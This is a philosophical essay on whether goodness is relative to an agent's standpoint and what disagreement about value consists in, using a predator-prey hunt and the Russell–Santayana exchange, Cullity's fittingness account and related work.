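# Whether goodness is relative to an agent's standpoint, and what disagreement about value consists in

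## Predator and prey, and the terms of the question

Value theory is the part of moral philosophy that deals with what goodness is and which things have it. In one of its long-running disputes, some philosophers hold that outcomes can be good or bad without qualification, so that everyone who ranks them correctly ranks them the same way. Others hold that an outcome is good only relative to a standpoint, meaning the features of an agent that goodness depends on, whether position, interests, attitudes or constitution. On that view, two agents can rank the same outcomes in opposite orders and both be right. A related dispute is over what two parties disagree about when they differ on whether something is good. A hunt provides a simple example of both disputes.

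### The hunt in numbers

Suppose a lioness is stalking an antelope. Both put the chance of a catch at 0.3, and both think it would rise to 0.5 if the wind changed and carried the lioness's scent away from the antelope. They also agree about everything else that bears on the hunt, such as the distance between them, the height of the grass and what will happen to each of them if the antelope gets away. The lioness scores 1 for a catch and 0 for an escape, and the antelope scores 0 for a catch and 1 for an escape.

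The expected value of the hunt for either animal is the sum of the outcomes' scores, each multiplied by its probability. For the lioness this is (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.3 before the wind changes and (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5 afterwards. For the antelope it is (0.3 × 0) + (0.7 × 1) = 0.7 before and (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5 afterwards. The same change in their shared belief raises the expected value by 0.2 for the lioness and lowers it by 0.2 for the antelope, so if either could choose the wind, the lioness would choose the change and the antelope would refuse it.

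More information about the hunt would not resolve their disagreement. If they had started with different estimates, say 0.4 for the lioness and 0.2 for the antelope, they could in principle have compared evidence and settled on 0.3. But the lioness would still have ranked a catch above an escape, and the antelope the reverse.

The starting figure of 0.3 is realistic for lions that hunt together. *Prey depletion and the effect of group size on cooperative hunting* (Creel, Goodheart and colleagues, 2026) cites George Schaller's counts from the Serengeti, where lions in groups made 82 kills in 273 hunts (0.30) and solitary lions made 37 in 249 (about 0.15). The evidence on wind is mixed. *Something in the wind* (Wijers, Trethowan and colleagues) reports that lions in Namibia's Etosha National Park stalk upwind or crosswind more often than downwind, and have more success when they do, but that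 lions in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater seemed to pay wind direction little attention. *Factors affecting the hunting success of male and female lions* (Funston, Mills and Biggs) lists wind orientation as one of seven variables that independently influenced whether a hunt succeeded in South Africa's Kruger National Park. The increase from 0.3 to 0.5 is invented, and the argument does not depend on its size.

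### What "opposite values" means here

*Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) explains that the scores representing an agent's preferences in expected utility theory are unique only up to a positive affine transformation. This means that anyone can multiply all of an agent's scores by the same positive number, and add the same constant to each, without changing what the agent prefers. If U is the old score and V = αU + β is the new one, with α greater than zero, then every expected value changes by the same rule and the order stays the same.

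With α = 100 and β = −100 for the antelope, an escape now scores 0 and a catch scores −100. The antelope and its preferences about the wind have not changed.

| | Chance of a catch | Lioness | Antelope | Antelope, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wind changes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −30 |
| After the wind changes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −50 |

The antelope stands to lose its life and the lioness a meal, and scores of 1 and 0 do not measure how those two losses compare. The two animals are therefore not shown to be equally well placed after the wind changes just because both original scores are 0.5. Nor does the lioness necessarily gain exactly what the antelope loses just because their original scores add up to 1 in both rows. The rescaling removes both the equality and the constant sum.

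The order stays reversed under any rescaling. Let p be the chance of a catch. If the lioness scores a catch at a and an escape at b, with a greater than b, her expected value is b + p(a − b), which rises as p rises. If the antelope scores a catch at c and an escape at d, with d greater than c, its expected value is d − p(d − c), which falls as p rises. So for any numbers that respect each animal's preference, a higher chance of a catch is better by the lioness's ranking and worse by the antelope's, which is all that "opposite values" means.

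### From animals to people

It is doubtful that a lioness estimates probabilities, and more doubtful that she believes a catch would be good. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, distinguishes full evaluative judgement from an unreflective tendency to experience something as called for, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its young. Full judgement needs language and reflection, because whoever makes a judgement must be able to step back and question it. Street thinks chimpanzees might share the unreflective capacity with humans, and treats the reflective one as having evolved late. Korsgaard, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, argues that any animal that guides its actions by its senses has to find things attractive or aversive, and so perceives the world evaluatively. Perceiving the world this way is still far from having a view about which outcome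 of a hunt is better.

This matters because two creatures' judgements can't conflict if the creatures make none. The hunt is best treated as a model of any two agents who can't both achieve their aims, and many such agents do make judgements.

For example, two tennis players are competing for the one gold medal in an Olympic final. Both think the underdog has a 0.3 chance of winning, and that a little rain would slow the court and raise that chance to 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as before, so the underdog hopes for rain and the favourite hopes for sun. But these two can talk, and they may well agree about a good deal. Both would rather play a fair match than a crooked one, and both would rank a final that puts them both in hospital below either result. They disagree about how to rank one pair of outcomes but agree about others, so a clash of aims that looks complete during the match need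 not extend to everything they value.

### Fact, value and the ways of being good

In these cases, agreeing on "every fact" means agreeing on everything one can describe without calling anything good or bad, such as distances, probabilities, injuries and who goes hungry. A claim of value ranks, commends or condemns things. This is only a working distinction. A philosopher who thinks that some outcomes really are better than others will reply that it is also a fact which outcome of the hunt is better, and that the lioness and the antelope are not described as agreeing on that fact.

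Something is *good for* someone when it benefits them or serves their purposes. (People also use the phrase loosely to mean "good in their opinion.") When a lioness catches an antelope, the catch is good for her and bad for the antelope. A zoologist could accept both claims, and so could the antelope if it could understand them. Such claims mention a particular creature, but if they are true, they are true no matter who makes them. We don't need a special theory of value to accept that what is good for one creature may be bad for another.

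*Neutral value*, by contrast, gives everyone the same ranking of outcomes. In *An Environmentalist's Lament on Predation*, Raterman (2008) makes a neutral judgement about hunts in general when he argues that a world in which no animal needed to prey on others would be, in a meaningful sense, a better world. He does not mean better for antelopes. He accepts that nobody wants predators to starve, and someone who sides with lions should accept his claim too.

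The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes two simple pictures of how there might be such a ranking. On the first, what is good outright is what is good from the universe's point of view, just as what is good for Jack is what is good from Jack's point of view. It is hard to explain what a point of view could be if Jack and the universe can both have one. On the second, goodness outright is the sum of what is good for each individual. This is difficult to apply to the hunt, because adding the antelope's good to the lioness's requires a common scale for a life and a meal, and their separate scores do not supply one.

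Some philosophers reject this kind of free-standing, neutral value. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, holds that everything good must be good for someone, and that there is no point of view from which to rank the creatures for whom things are good. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, she accepts that this prevents her from saying which of two states of affairs is better when the goods in them belong to different creatures. For example, she cannot say whether a fed lioness and a dead antelope are better than a hungry lioness and a live antelope. She prefers to call value "tethered" to the creature for whom a thing is good, rather than merely relative, and leaves room for things that are good from everyone's point of view and in that sense good absolutely.

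*Value realism* is the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitudes to them are. Street, who argues against it, distinguishes it from the common-sense view that people can make mistakes about value. Both sides can accept the common-sense view, since someone might have a reason that they fail to notice but would recognise after enough reflection. Realists also hold that some truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes, including those that people would have after reflecting. A realist might hold, for example, that the antelope's pain is bad even if every creature that considered it were indifferent.

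Realism and neutral value often go together, but they are separate ideas. A realist could hold that the lioness's biology settles what is good for her, regardless of what anyone feels about it, and still deny that she and the antelope share any ranking of what is good. An anti-realist could hold that a single ranking binds everyone, but only because every agent's attitudes would converge on it after reflection.

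*Relativism about value* is the view that claims about what is good are true or false only relative to a standpoint. On this view, "A catch would be good" is true relative to the lioness's standpoint and false relative to the antelope's, and the question of whether it is true apart from any standpoint is incomplete. Relativists go beyond the truism that a catch is good for the lioness and bad for the antelope. They hold that goodness itself, by which everyone was supposed to rank outcomes, is always relative to a standpoint.

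*Perspectivism about value* is the view that anyone who values anything does so from a standpoint. Some perspectivists deny that there is neutral value. Others accept neutral value and think each standpoint gives a partial view of it. The philosopher Graham Oddie belongs to the second group. He treats desires as experiences of value and, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Value, Reality and Desire*, accepts a world of neutral value but does not consider it a defect that desires differ between agents. On a view like Oddie's, the lioness and the antelope in a hunt could be responding to the same values from different standpoints.

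### Two questions

The lioness and the antelope rank the outcomes in opposite orders, but concluding from this that goodness is relative takes at least one further premise. Philosophers have long drawn conclusions about the nature of value from opposed evaluations. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, cites the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks good what another thinks bad and concluded that "there is nothing by nature good or bad". Some philosophers instead draw a relativist conclusion from opposed aims. But every position just described is consistent with the numbers. A believer in neutral value can accept both rankings and add that each animal ranks the outcomes by its own interests, which need not match what is better overall.

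The other question is whether a difference like this is a disagreement at all. Cullity (2015), in *Neutral and Relative Value*, describes two parents whose children compete for the same job. When one parent's daughter gets it, that parent celebrates and the other is disappointed. Cullity thinks we should reject the question of which parent is correct, because their judgements differ without disagreeing. He compares them to two card players facing each other across a table, one of whom says the draw pile is on the left while the other says it is on the right. Other differences over value do seem to be contradictions, as when one person thinks it good that some people get pleasure from violent pornography and another thinks it bad. Pointing out that these two people have different standpoints would not settle the matter.

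Whether the lioness and the antelope disagree depends on what a disagreement is. Tersman sets out two accounts of moral disagreement that carry over to value in general. On the first, people disagree when they give inconsistent verdicts on the same claim, as when Jane believes that eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it. On the second, which suits philosophers who think that moral convictions are desires or similar attitudes, people disagree when they have desires that cannot all be satisfied. The lioness and the antelope disagree sharply on the second account, but not on the first, because there is no claim that one accepts and the other rejects. The same is true of the tennis players until one of them says that it would be good, and not just good for the speaker, if the underdog won.

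The answers to the two questions constrain each other. One card player says "left" and the other says "right" because the draw pile has a definite place on the table and they sit in different places around it. If the lioness and the antelope differ only in that way, their difference is weak evidence against a single value that both of them face. If they do disagree, a relativist who counts both of them right has to explain what they disagree about.

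## The argument from opposed aims to relative goodness

The hunt does not by itself show that goodness is relative. An argument from one to the other might go like this:

1. The lioness and the antelope agree on every fact about the hunt.
2. They value its outcome in opposite ways.
3. Neither of them is mistaken.
4. If goodness were neutral, at least one of them would be mistaken.
5. So goodness is not neutral. It is relative to a standpoint.

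Premise 4 seems true, assuming that each animal, in ranking the outcomes, is trying to say which would be better outright. If the neutral ranking puts a catch above an escape, the antelope is wrong. If it puts an escape above a catch, the lioness is wrong. If it ranks them equally, both are wrong.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that neither animal is mistaken. The animals' agreement about the facts seems to support this claim by ruling out the usual sources of error, such as misjudging the distance or the wind, but it rules out every error only if someone who has all the other facts right, and reasons well from them, can't be wrong about value. Value realists deny this, since they count the badness of the antelope's death as one more fact, which the lioness could miss. So defending premise 3 by pointing to premise 1 begs the question against realism.

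A better reason to accept premise 3 is that it seems true. Many people who consider the hunt with no theory of value in mind would say that neither animal is mistaken. The premise helps to entail the conclusion, but so do the premises of every valid argument. A premise begs the question when nobody would accept it without already accepting the conclusion, and plenty of realists would grant that a lioness makes no mistake in wanting to eat.

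The argument is ambiguous, because valuing a catch could mean wanting it or judging that it would be good outright. If the animals merely want different things, it is easy to accept that neither is mistaken, but premise 4 is false. A realist can allow that neither of Cullity's two parents is mistaken in wanting their own child to get the job, even if it would be better outright for one particular child to get it. If the animals are judging what is good outright, premise 4 is true, but it is much less obvious that neither is mistaken. The argument works only if both premises are true on the same reading of "value".

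### Ways out

One reply is that the two animals value different things. The lioness wants a meal and the antelope wants to stay alive. A fresh carcass would satisfy the lioness, and the antelope would have no objection. They could agree that meals are good, that deaths are bad, and that a catch involves both. In *The Elements of Ethics*, Bertrand Russell (1910) similarly traced some apparent differences over value to whether people judge a thing alone or as part of a larger whole. Compassion, for example, is good, although somebody's misfortune is an essential part of it.

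But the lioness and the antelope can't separate the meal from the death. A change in the wind makes both more likely, and the animals still rank the combined outcome in opposite orders. In some conflicts, both sides care about the same thing. In *The Meaning of Good and Bad*, the second section of the same essay, Russell mentions a man who desires another man's pain, which is exactly what the other man wants to avoid.

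Perhaps, then, each animal has a view only about its own good. The lioness is right that a catch would be good for her, the antelope is right that it would be bad for him, and neither has considered which outcome would be better outright. Premise 4 then fails, because they can't be wrong about a question on which they have no opinion. This is the most natural account of the hunt, and it leaves the relativist with only the truism that what is good for one creature may be bad for another. But it doesn't cover people who make claims about more than their own good. If one tennis player says it would be good all round for the underdog to win, and the other denies it, both have opinions about what is good outright.

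The animals may also have no view about what is good, and they don't need one to hunt or flee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy* remarks in passing that desire is enough for action. If the antelope has no such view, it avoids mistakes about value only because it makes no judgments about value. People, too, can want things without judging them good. Russell's example is someone who prefers bridge to poetry but thinks it better to prefer poetry to bridge. Likewise, the favourite in the tennis final can hope for sun without believing that the world would be better if she won.

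A realist can also accept that both parties are judging what is good outright, and say that one of them is wrong. Someone who agrees with Raterman that a world without predation would be better might say the lioness is wrong. As Russell says, the difficulty of discovering a truth does not show that there is no truth to discover, so the realist doesn't have to prove that she is wrong. Her need to eat doesn't count against the view either, since people can be wrong without being to blame. But the realist must still explain what her mistake is, given that it isn't about anything other than what is good, and how someone in her position could discover it.

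Finally, the step from "not neutral" to "relative" can be challenged, because perhaps nothing is good at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Russell defended this view in 1922. He held that judgements of good and bad are meant to be objective, but that there is no property of goodness for them to be about, so they are all false. On this view, premise 3 is wrong about any two parties who make such judgements, because both are mistaken. Others who reject neutral goodness keep premise 3 by saying that "good" expresses a wish or an attitude, so calling something good states nothing that could be false. Then neither party is mistaken and goodness is not neutral, but it is not relative either. To reach relativity, the argument needs a further premise, that some claims about what is good are true.

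None of these replies refutes relativism, but they show that the hunt gives it little support. We readily accept that neither party is mistaken in cases like the hunt and the tennis final, where the parties may only want different things. The two people in Cullity's pornography case are judging what is good outright, but few of us would start by assuming that neither is mistaken.

### Sextus and Nietzsche

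Sextus Empiricus, the sceptic whom Tersman cites, argued that nothing is good by nature by comparing goodness with heat and cold. Fire heats by nature and snow chills by nature, and everyone finds fire hot and snow cold. But nothing strikes everyone as good. Sextus assumes that anything good by nature would do so, and he does not need to assume that neither side in a disagreement is mistaken. A realist can reject his assumption, because fire warms people whatever they think about it, but recognising what is good may take experience or reflection that some people lack. Even if nothing is good by nature, it does not follow that things are good relative to a standpoint. As a sceptic, Sextus wanted his readers to suspend judgement on such matters rather than adopt a new theory of them.

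In section 13 of the first essay of *The Genealogy of Morals* (1887), Nietzsche describes lambs that bear a grudge against the birds of prey that carry them off. The lambs tell each other that the birds are evil, and that whoever is least like a bird of prey, such as a lamb, must be good. Nietzsche does not object to the lambs setting up this ideal. He imagines the birds looking on a little mockingly and replying that they bear the good lambs no grudge, because "nothing is tastier than a tender lamb."

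Nietzsche's example of the lambs and the birds of prey resembles the argument from opposed aims, but its conclusion is about blame. He thinks it unsurprising that the lambs resent the birds, but denies that this is a reason to blame the birds for taking lambs. To blame them, the lambs have to believe that behind a bird's strength there is a neutral subject who could choose whether to use it. Nietzsche thinks no such subject exists. People speak as though lightning were separate from its flash, and they separate a strong man from his strength in the same way. He argues that the weak hold on to the belief in such a subject because it lets them hold the strong responsible for being strong and count their own weakness as a merit, as if they had chosen it.

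So the lambs, or the people they stand for, do make a mistake, but it is about what agents are rather than about value. This puts them outside the argument from opposed aims, in which the two sides agree on the facts. The evaluations aren't symmetrical either, because the lambs call the birds evil but the birds don't call the lambs evil. Nor does Nietzsche say that "birds of prey are evil" is true from the lambs' standpoint and false from the birds'. He does not treat the two sides as equals. In his preface he asks what moral values are worth and whether they have helped or hindered human well-being, and just before the passage about the lambs he laments the taming of European man. That passage doesn't settle whether he claims any authority for this preference beyond his own standpoint.

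Nietzsche offers an explanation of why lambs would come to call birds of prey evil. But explaining how someone came to hold a view does not show that it is false, or that it is true only for them.

### Russell's case for impersonal goodness

The most direct confrontation over the argument came shortly before the First World War. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore had argued that nobody can define goodness in other terms, whether as pleasure, what people desire or anything else that science or common sense describes. Russell converted to this view. Ruja, in *Russell on the Meaning of "Good"*, reports that Russell told Moore in a letter that his *The Elements of Ethics* was simply a condensed and popular version of Moore's book.

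Russell argues against the view that "good" just means "desired". On this view, if I desire your suffering, then your suffering is good for me and bad for you, and there is no further question of whether it is good. He replies that ethics needs an impersonal sense of "good", in which a thing is good if it ought to exist on its own account, no matter who will enjoy it. He does not think it could be true for me that a thing ought to exist and true for you that it ought not, so if we differ about that, one of us is mistaken. He also argues that "desired" is not what the word means. Someone who learns that a pentagon is a figure with five sides accepts this as information about a word, but someone who hears that the good is the desired will stop to consider whether it is true.

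Russell supports this by arguing that if X, in calling a thing good, means only that it pleases X, and Y, in denying it, means only that it does not please Y, then they have nothing to debate. It would be as if X said "I am eating a pigeon-pie" and Y answered that this was false because Y was eating nothing. Later, in discussing right and wrong conduct, he adds that if approval were a mere emotion, we could not reason with a man about what is right. When one man approves of an act and another disapproves, we hold that one of them is mistaken, which we do not do when one likes oysters and the other dislikes them.

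The pigeon-pie argument shows that if two people contradict each other when one calls something good and the other calls it bad, "good" can't just mean "pleasing to me". But it doesn't show that people with opposed values always contradict each other. Russell accepts that people who differ about oysters don't, and the same could be true of the lioness and the antelope. So he needs a reason to think that differences over value are unlike differences over oysters, and his reason is that we argue about what is right.

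That reason fits badly with Russell's admission later in the essay that the judgement that a thing is good in itself must in the end be immediate, and that no argument for it would appeal to someone whose immediate judgement was the opposite. He thinks such ultimate differences are very rare, because most disputes come from confusing means with ends or from a bad theory. Even over retributive punishment, which nearly everyone once thought good and many now condemn, he suspects that theory is distorting people's judgement. Some may have reasoned that God created hell, and therefore that retribution must be good. But where an ultimate difference remains, Russell still holds that one side is mistaken, even though we can't reason with the other person. So by his own account, whether a judgement is true or false doesn't depend on our being able to argue about it.

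He admits that we cannot logically refute someone who denies that there is a general good, unless we can find some other opinion they hold that implies there is one. He thinks that everyone does hold such an opinion. He suggests that most people who say "good" only means "what I desire" would still agree that it is better for two people's desires to be satisfied than for only one person's.

### Santayana's reply

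George Santayana, a philosopher at Harvard, replied in a review that, according to Ruja, first appeared in August 1911. Santayana (1913) reprinted it in *Winds Of Doctrine* as "Hypostatic Ethics". To hypostatise an abstraction is to treat it as a thing that exists in its own right, and Santayana thought Russell and Moore had done this to goodness.

Santayana accepts that "good" is indefinable but denies that this makes goodness unconditional. We can't define green either, yet the same blade of grass may look green from one point of view and not from another. He thinks we also can't explain the difference between right and left without relying on that difference. But a thing is to the right only for someone looking in a certain direction, and it is truly to the left for someone looking the opposite way. He compares Russell to a person who hears that people at opposite ends of the earth call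 opposite directions "up" and concludes that only one of them can be right. Russell had said that good and bad belong to objects just as much as round and square do, but Santayana points out that even round and square can belong to the same object, if it is a cylinder.

As for the oysters, Santayana says that Russell wants us to keep our prejudices so that we will still have something to quarrel about. He holds that we can argue about means, because those are questions of cause and effect, but that people choose or aim at an ultimate good rather than hold an opinion about it, and preferring it is neither correct nor incorrect. This is a version of premise 3, and Santayana uses it to explain the habit that impressed Russell. We tend to be tolerant about oysters and intolerant about character, but most of humanity has also been intolerant about food, and has found people who eat pork, beans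 or frogs' legs hateful. People's readiness to condemn one another is therefore a poor guide to which of their differences are about a truth.

Santayana also thinks that Russell's method counts against his own position. To show that pleasure is not the only good, Russell appeals to judgements that nearly everyone would share. He says, for example, that if two enemies each took pleasure in a false belief that the other was being tortured, we would not think this a good state of affairs. Santayana compares this to Plato's argument that nobody would choose the life of an oyster, with pleasure but no knowledge. People do refuse such a life, but he says that they refuse it because of the kind of creatures they are, and that a mystic, or perhaps an oyster, might accept it. Even if all human beings agreed that something was good, that would not show that its goodness was independent of human nature.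 This is a fair objection to treating agreement as proof, but it doesn't prove that goodness depends on human nature, since a realist can say that human nature enables us to recognise some goods that oysters can't.

### Constitution and error

A relativist who ties goodness to people's desires has difficulty explaining how anyone could be wrong about what is good for them. Santayana avoids this difficulty by saying that what is "really" good for a creature depends on its constitution, meaning the bodily dispositions and instincts that make it the creature it is. In his view, conscious desires express the natural relations that make one thing good for another, but do not create them. The same substance can be food for one body and poison for another, and a child, or even a doctor, may mistake one for the other. Whiskey is more intoxicating than coffee for human beings, and anyone who denies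 this is wrong. But he says it would be strange to conclude that whiskey is intoxicating in itself and "stands dead drunk in its bottle".

This gives Santayana a way to criticise desires without appealing to neutral value. Any desire, however capricious, gives its object some real value, because the desire represents some interest of the person who has it. But a passing fancy can be bad if it thwarts that person's more comprehensive interests. By this standard, an antelope that wandered towards a lioness out of curiosity would be making a mistake, although the lioness stalking it would not. Santayana argues that this makes relativism better than Russell's theory at explaining self-criticism, since we can judge a desire wrong only if we have something to measure it against.

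It is not always clear what a person's comprehensive interests are, though. Suppose that a gifted painter's ambition is ruining her health. If her comprehensive interests are whatever her body needs to survive, then painting is bad for her. If they are the purposes she has settled on after reflection, it may be good for her. Santayana speaks of the interests of people "whom reflection and settled purposes" have made into individuals, which suggests that he means settled purposes, but his examples of food, poison and whiskey suggest bodily needs. A lioness has one set of interests on almost any account, but a person may have several, and saying which is the most comprehensive looks like another judgement of value.

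### Tigers and chivalry

Russell thought it evident that a greater good for A is better than a lesser good for B, whoever A and B are. Santayana replies that this holds only if A and B are mere letters rather than actual creatures. We have to imagine another creature's good with some sympathy to compare it with our own, and the value we give it depends on how far our sympathy extends. He can imagine a world in which all wills cooperated and everyone sympathised perfectly with everyone else. But tigers could not accept this ideal, because it would eliminate ferocity, which he says is "the chief glory of the universe" in their eyes. He concludes that calling ferocity intrinsically detestable is misplaced, and that the goods different natures pursue are incommensurable, meaning they cannot be compared on a common scale.

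Santayana thinks people who accepted this would go on fighting, but "not with poisoned arrows". They would still follow their own sense of justice, since they could have no higher duty, but they would treat opponents as an obstacle rather than as wicked or illogical. He calls this attitude chivalry, and describes it as recognising the inward justification of the enemies we fight. By contrast, he argues, someone who believes in absolute goodness may exterminate his enemies with a good conscience, and Russell's refutation of egoism would only encourage him to say that he was establishing the absolute good.

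The Stanford Encyclopedia entry observes that this is a reason to wish nobody believed in objective goodness, not a reason to think there is none. Relativism also probably would not have the effect Santayana hopes for. On his own view, chivalry is good only relative to natures that have some use for it. He says that a conscientious tyrant would be wretched, but by his standard a perfectly happy tyrant would be making no mistake. Nietzsche's birds of prey are already chivalrous in a way, since they bear the lambs no grudge, but this does not protect the lambs.

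### Russell changes his mind

Russell read the review soon after it came out. Ruja quotes a letter of September 1911 in which Russell said that Santayana's ethics could hardly be right, but that "it is hard to feel sure". In 1927 Russell wrote that *Winds of Doctrine* had "partly" led him to give up Moore's view. In a later memoir he credited the book without that qualification, but added that he had never managed to be as comfortable without Moore's view as Santayana was.

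It isn't obvious which of Santayana's arguments persuaded Russell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that in Santayana's book "arguments are conspicuous by their absence". Ruja suggests that Russell was returning to an old opinion. In a paper of 1897, before his conversion, he had told a Cambridge discussion society that he could see no way of distinguishing the good from the desired, and had challenged Moore to supply one. Ruja thinks that Russell had never quite abandoned this view, and that a little mockery was enough to revive it. The war also influenced him. In 1915 he wrote of his disgust at the outburst of righteousness in every nation, and he came to share Santayana's hope that people who gave up objective values would be less cruel.

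He gave his own argument in 1916. If we can explain why people value what they do without supposing that anything is absolutely good, then by Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more than we need, we have no reason to suppose it. The encyclopedia entry strengthens this argument by appealing to disagreement. Moore thought that pleasure was not the only good, while Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher of the previous generation, thought that it was. Moore would have had to explain Sidgwick's error by something other than contact with real goodness, such as temperament or upbringing. It would then be hard to say why the same kind of explanation should not cover Moore's own judgements.

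This argument is better than the one from the hunt because it relies only on what would explain both sides' opinions, without assuming that neither side is mistaken. It isn't decisive, since a follower of Moore can reply that our knowledge of logic and mathematics is just as hard to explain in natural terms, yet few people conclude that there are no mathematical truths. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only the claim that there is no neutral goodness, which leaves several possibilities open.

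Russell did not settle on relativism about what is good. In 1922 he argued that all judgements of good and bad are false. He proposed that when we call something good, we mean that it has a property shared by the things we approve of and absent from the things we disapprove of, and he held that there is no such property. The encyclopedia entry applies his own objection from 1910 to this proposal. If you and I approve of different things, we mean different things by "good", so again we have nothing to debate. For most of his later life he held instead that "X is good" expresses a wish that everyone should desire X. He said that he couldn't refute the arguments for this view but could not believe that "all that is wrong with wanton cruelty is that I don't like it".

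### Does the left-and-right analogy prove anything?

Ruja thinks that Russell could have answered Santayana. He objects that "right" is definable, for instance as the side towards the east when a person faces north. But this definition still mentions the direction in which someone is facing, so being on the right is still relative. Ruja also argues that when Moore and Russell called goodness indefinable, they meant that it has no parts, and that something without parts depends on nothing and is therefore absolute. This doesn't follow, because a quality with no parts might still belong to things only under certain conditions, as Santayana says green does.

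Russell had reasoned that if one person calls a thing good and another calls it bad, one of them must be mistaken. Santayana's example of left and right is a counterexample to this form of reasoning, because one person can say a thing is on the left, another can say it is on the right, and both can be correct. Russell can't rely on it unless he first shows that "good" is not relative in the way "left" is.

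Santayana doesn't show that "good" is relative in the way "left" is. We know that "left" is relative because of how people use the word. Cullity's card players would stop disputing whether the draw pile is on the left as soon as they noticed where they were sitting, and each could work out what the other would say. "Good for" behaves like this. If the lioness and the antelope could talk, they could settle whether a catch would be good by adding "for me". Claims about what is good outright often don't behave this way. Someone who thinks it bad to enjoy another person's pain will not withdraw the claim on learning that the person who enjoys it has a cruel constitution, and may well say that the constitution is part of what is bad. Santayana would call this a prejudice and Russell would call it a judgement, and neither the comparison with left and right nor Russell's comparison with round and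 square shows which of them is correct.

The examples of food and whiskey support Santayana less than they seem to, because they are about what things do to bodies. Russell had already dealt with such cases by arguing that a thing can be good for me and bad for you only in the sense that it has good effects on me and bad effects on you, and that those effects are good or bad impersonally. He could agree that meat keeps a tiger alive because of the tiger's constitution and still ask whether it is good that the tiger lives. Santayana thinks this question has no answer apart from some creature's nature. He may be right, but to say so he needs a sense in which the tiger's survival is good relative to the tiger that means more than that meat nourishes tigers or that tigers want to live.

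## What it means for something to be good relative to an agent

The phrase "good relative to" has no obvious meaning in ordinary English. People say that things are good, or good for someone, but only philosophers say that things are good *relative to* someone. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, doubts that anything deserves the name, and challenges the philosophers who use the phrase to explain what it has to do with goodness.

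He criticises a kind of moral theory on which each agent ought always to bring about as much as possible of what is good relative to that agent. He compares it with an invented theory that replaces "good" with "orange". Most readers won't know what "orange relative to" means, and telling them that it is orange relativised to agents doesn't help. If "good relative to" just names whatever relation makes the theory's verdicts come out right, then the two theories differ only in their labels, and the word "good" makes one of them sound attractive without adding anything to it.

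Schroeder doesn't object to technical terms as such. Physicists were right to believe in electrons because of what electrons explain, even though nobody had an everyday idea of an electron. But nobody expects claims about where electrons are to sound plausible before we have the theory. Philosophers who believe in relative goodness often expect their claims about it to sound plausible in advance, as the claim that pain is bad does. They can expect this only if we already have some grasp of relative goodness that doesn't come from their theories.

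### Three senses of "good for"

To understand what it means for something to be good relative to an agent, it is natural to start with the phrase "good for". Cullity finds three ordinary meanings in it. Something that is good for me may benefit me, serve my purposes, or be good according to me. In Cullity's example, two parents have children competing for one job. Suppose I am one of the parents, and my daughter gets the job instead of your son. Her success may well benefit me, since she might stop borrowing my car, and it may serve some purpose of mine. But I needn't be thinking of either when I think it good that she got the job, and it would make sense for me to be pleased even if I gained nothing.

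A critic might say that you and I are responding to different things, because I am pleased about my daughter's success and you are disappointed by your son's failure. Cullity therefore changes the example so that our children apply for different but equally good jobs, and both succeed. I should be able to see that your son's success is good even if I have never met him. Still, it makes sense for me to celebrate my daughter's news and not his. "Good according to me" can't capture this difference, because both successes are good according to me.

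Schroeder agrees that relative goodness can't be benefit, and adds a reason from the theories themselves. Promises and family ties often require sacrifices. If I have promised to spend my holiday nursing a sick relative, keeping the promise may be worse for me than breaking it, but a believer in relative goodness wants to say that keeping it is better relative to me. Benefit also extends to things that aren't agents, since rain is good for trees.

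### What an event merits, and from whom

Cullity's own answer begins with an old idea, that good things are those that merit a favourable response and bad things are those that merit an unfavourable one. He uses "fitting" for the relation between a response and an object that merits it. We often express this relation with a suffix. A praiseworthy action merits praise, and a shameful one merits shame. But such words don't always express this relation. Someone who calls a lecture boring may only be reporting that it bored people, not that it merited boredom.

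A fitting response is also not always the best one to have, all things considered. Praise for a brave informer could be fitting and still get the informer killed. And some reasons for a response don't make it fitting. If somebody offers me money to praise a mediocre poem, I have a reason to praise it, but the offer doesn't make the poem more praiseworthy.

Fittingness sometimes seems to relate only two things, a response and its object. Nelson Mandela's achievement merits praise, regardless of any facts about the person praising it. But sometimes fittingness also involves a third thing, the responder. A plate of oysters may be desirable for you and not for me, because you would enjoy it and I would not. Russell used oysters as an example of a difference in which nobody is mistaken. On Cullity's account, nobody is mistaken because the oysters merit your desire but not mine.

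If something is good when it merits a favourable response, and what it merits can depend on who is responding, then something can be good relative to one person and not to another. An object O is good relative to a person x if and only if it is fitting for x to favour O. If my daughter gets a job, her success merits celebration from me because I am her parent, but not from you. It may merit your disappointment if your son wanted the same job.

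On this account, people can be wrong about what is good relative to them. Suppose I am suffering from depression and feel no joy when my daughter tells me she got the job. Her success may no longer be good according to me, but it still merits celebration from me. Cullity thinks we have to say this to explain why my depression is an impairment, since it stops me from responding to something I would otherwise respond to. I could also make the opposite mistake and celebrate a success that didn't merit it, for instance if my daughter had forged a reference to get the job.

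Accepting relative goodness of this kind doesn't commit anyone to relativism about value. You and I can agree that my daughter's success is good relative to me, just as we can agree that meat is good for lions, and still think that some things are good without qualification.

### Points of view and attitudes

Fritzson (2016), in *Good, Good For, and Good Relative To*, also separates relative goodness from what is good for someone, but explains relative goodness differently. He proposes that something is good relative to a person when it is good from that person's point of view. He recognises that this doesn't fully explain what relative goodness is until we know what determines a point of view, and he proposes that the person's attitudes for and against things determine it.

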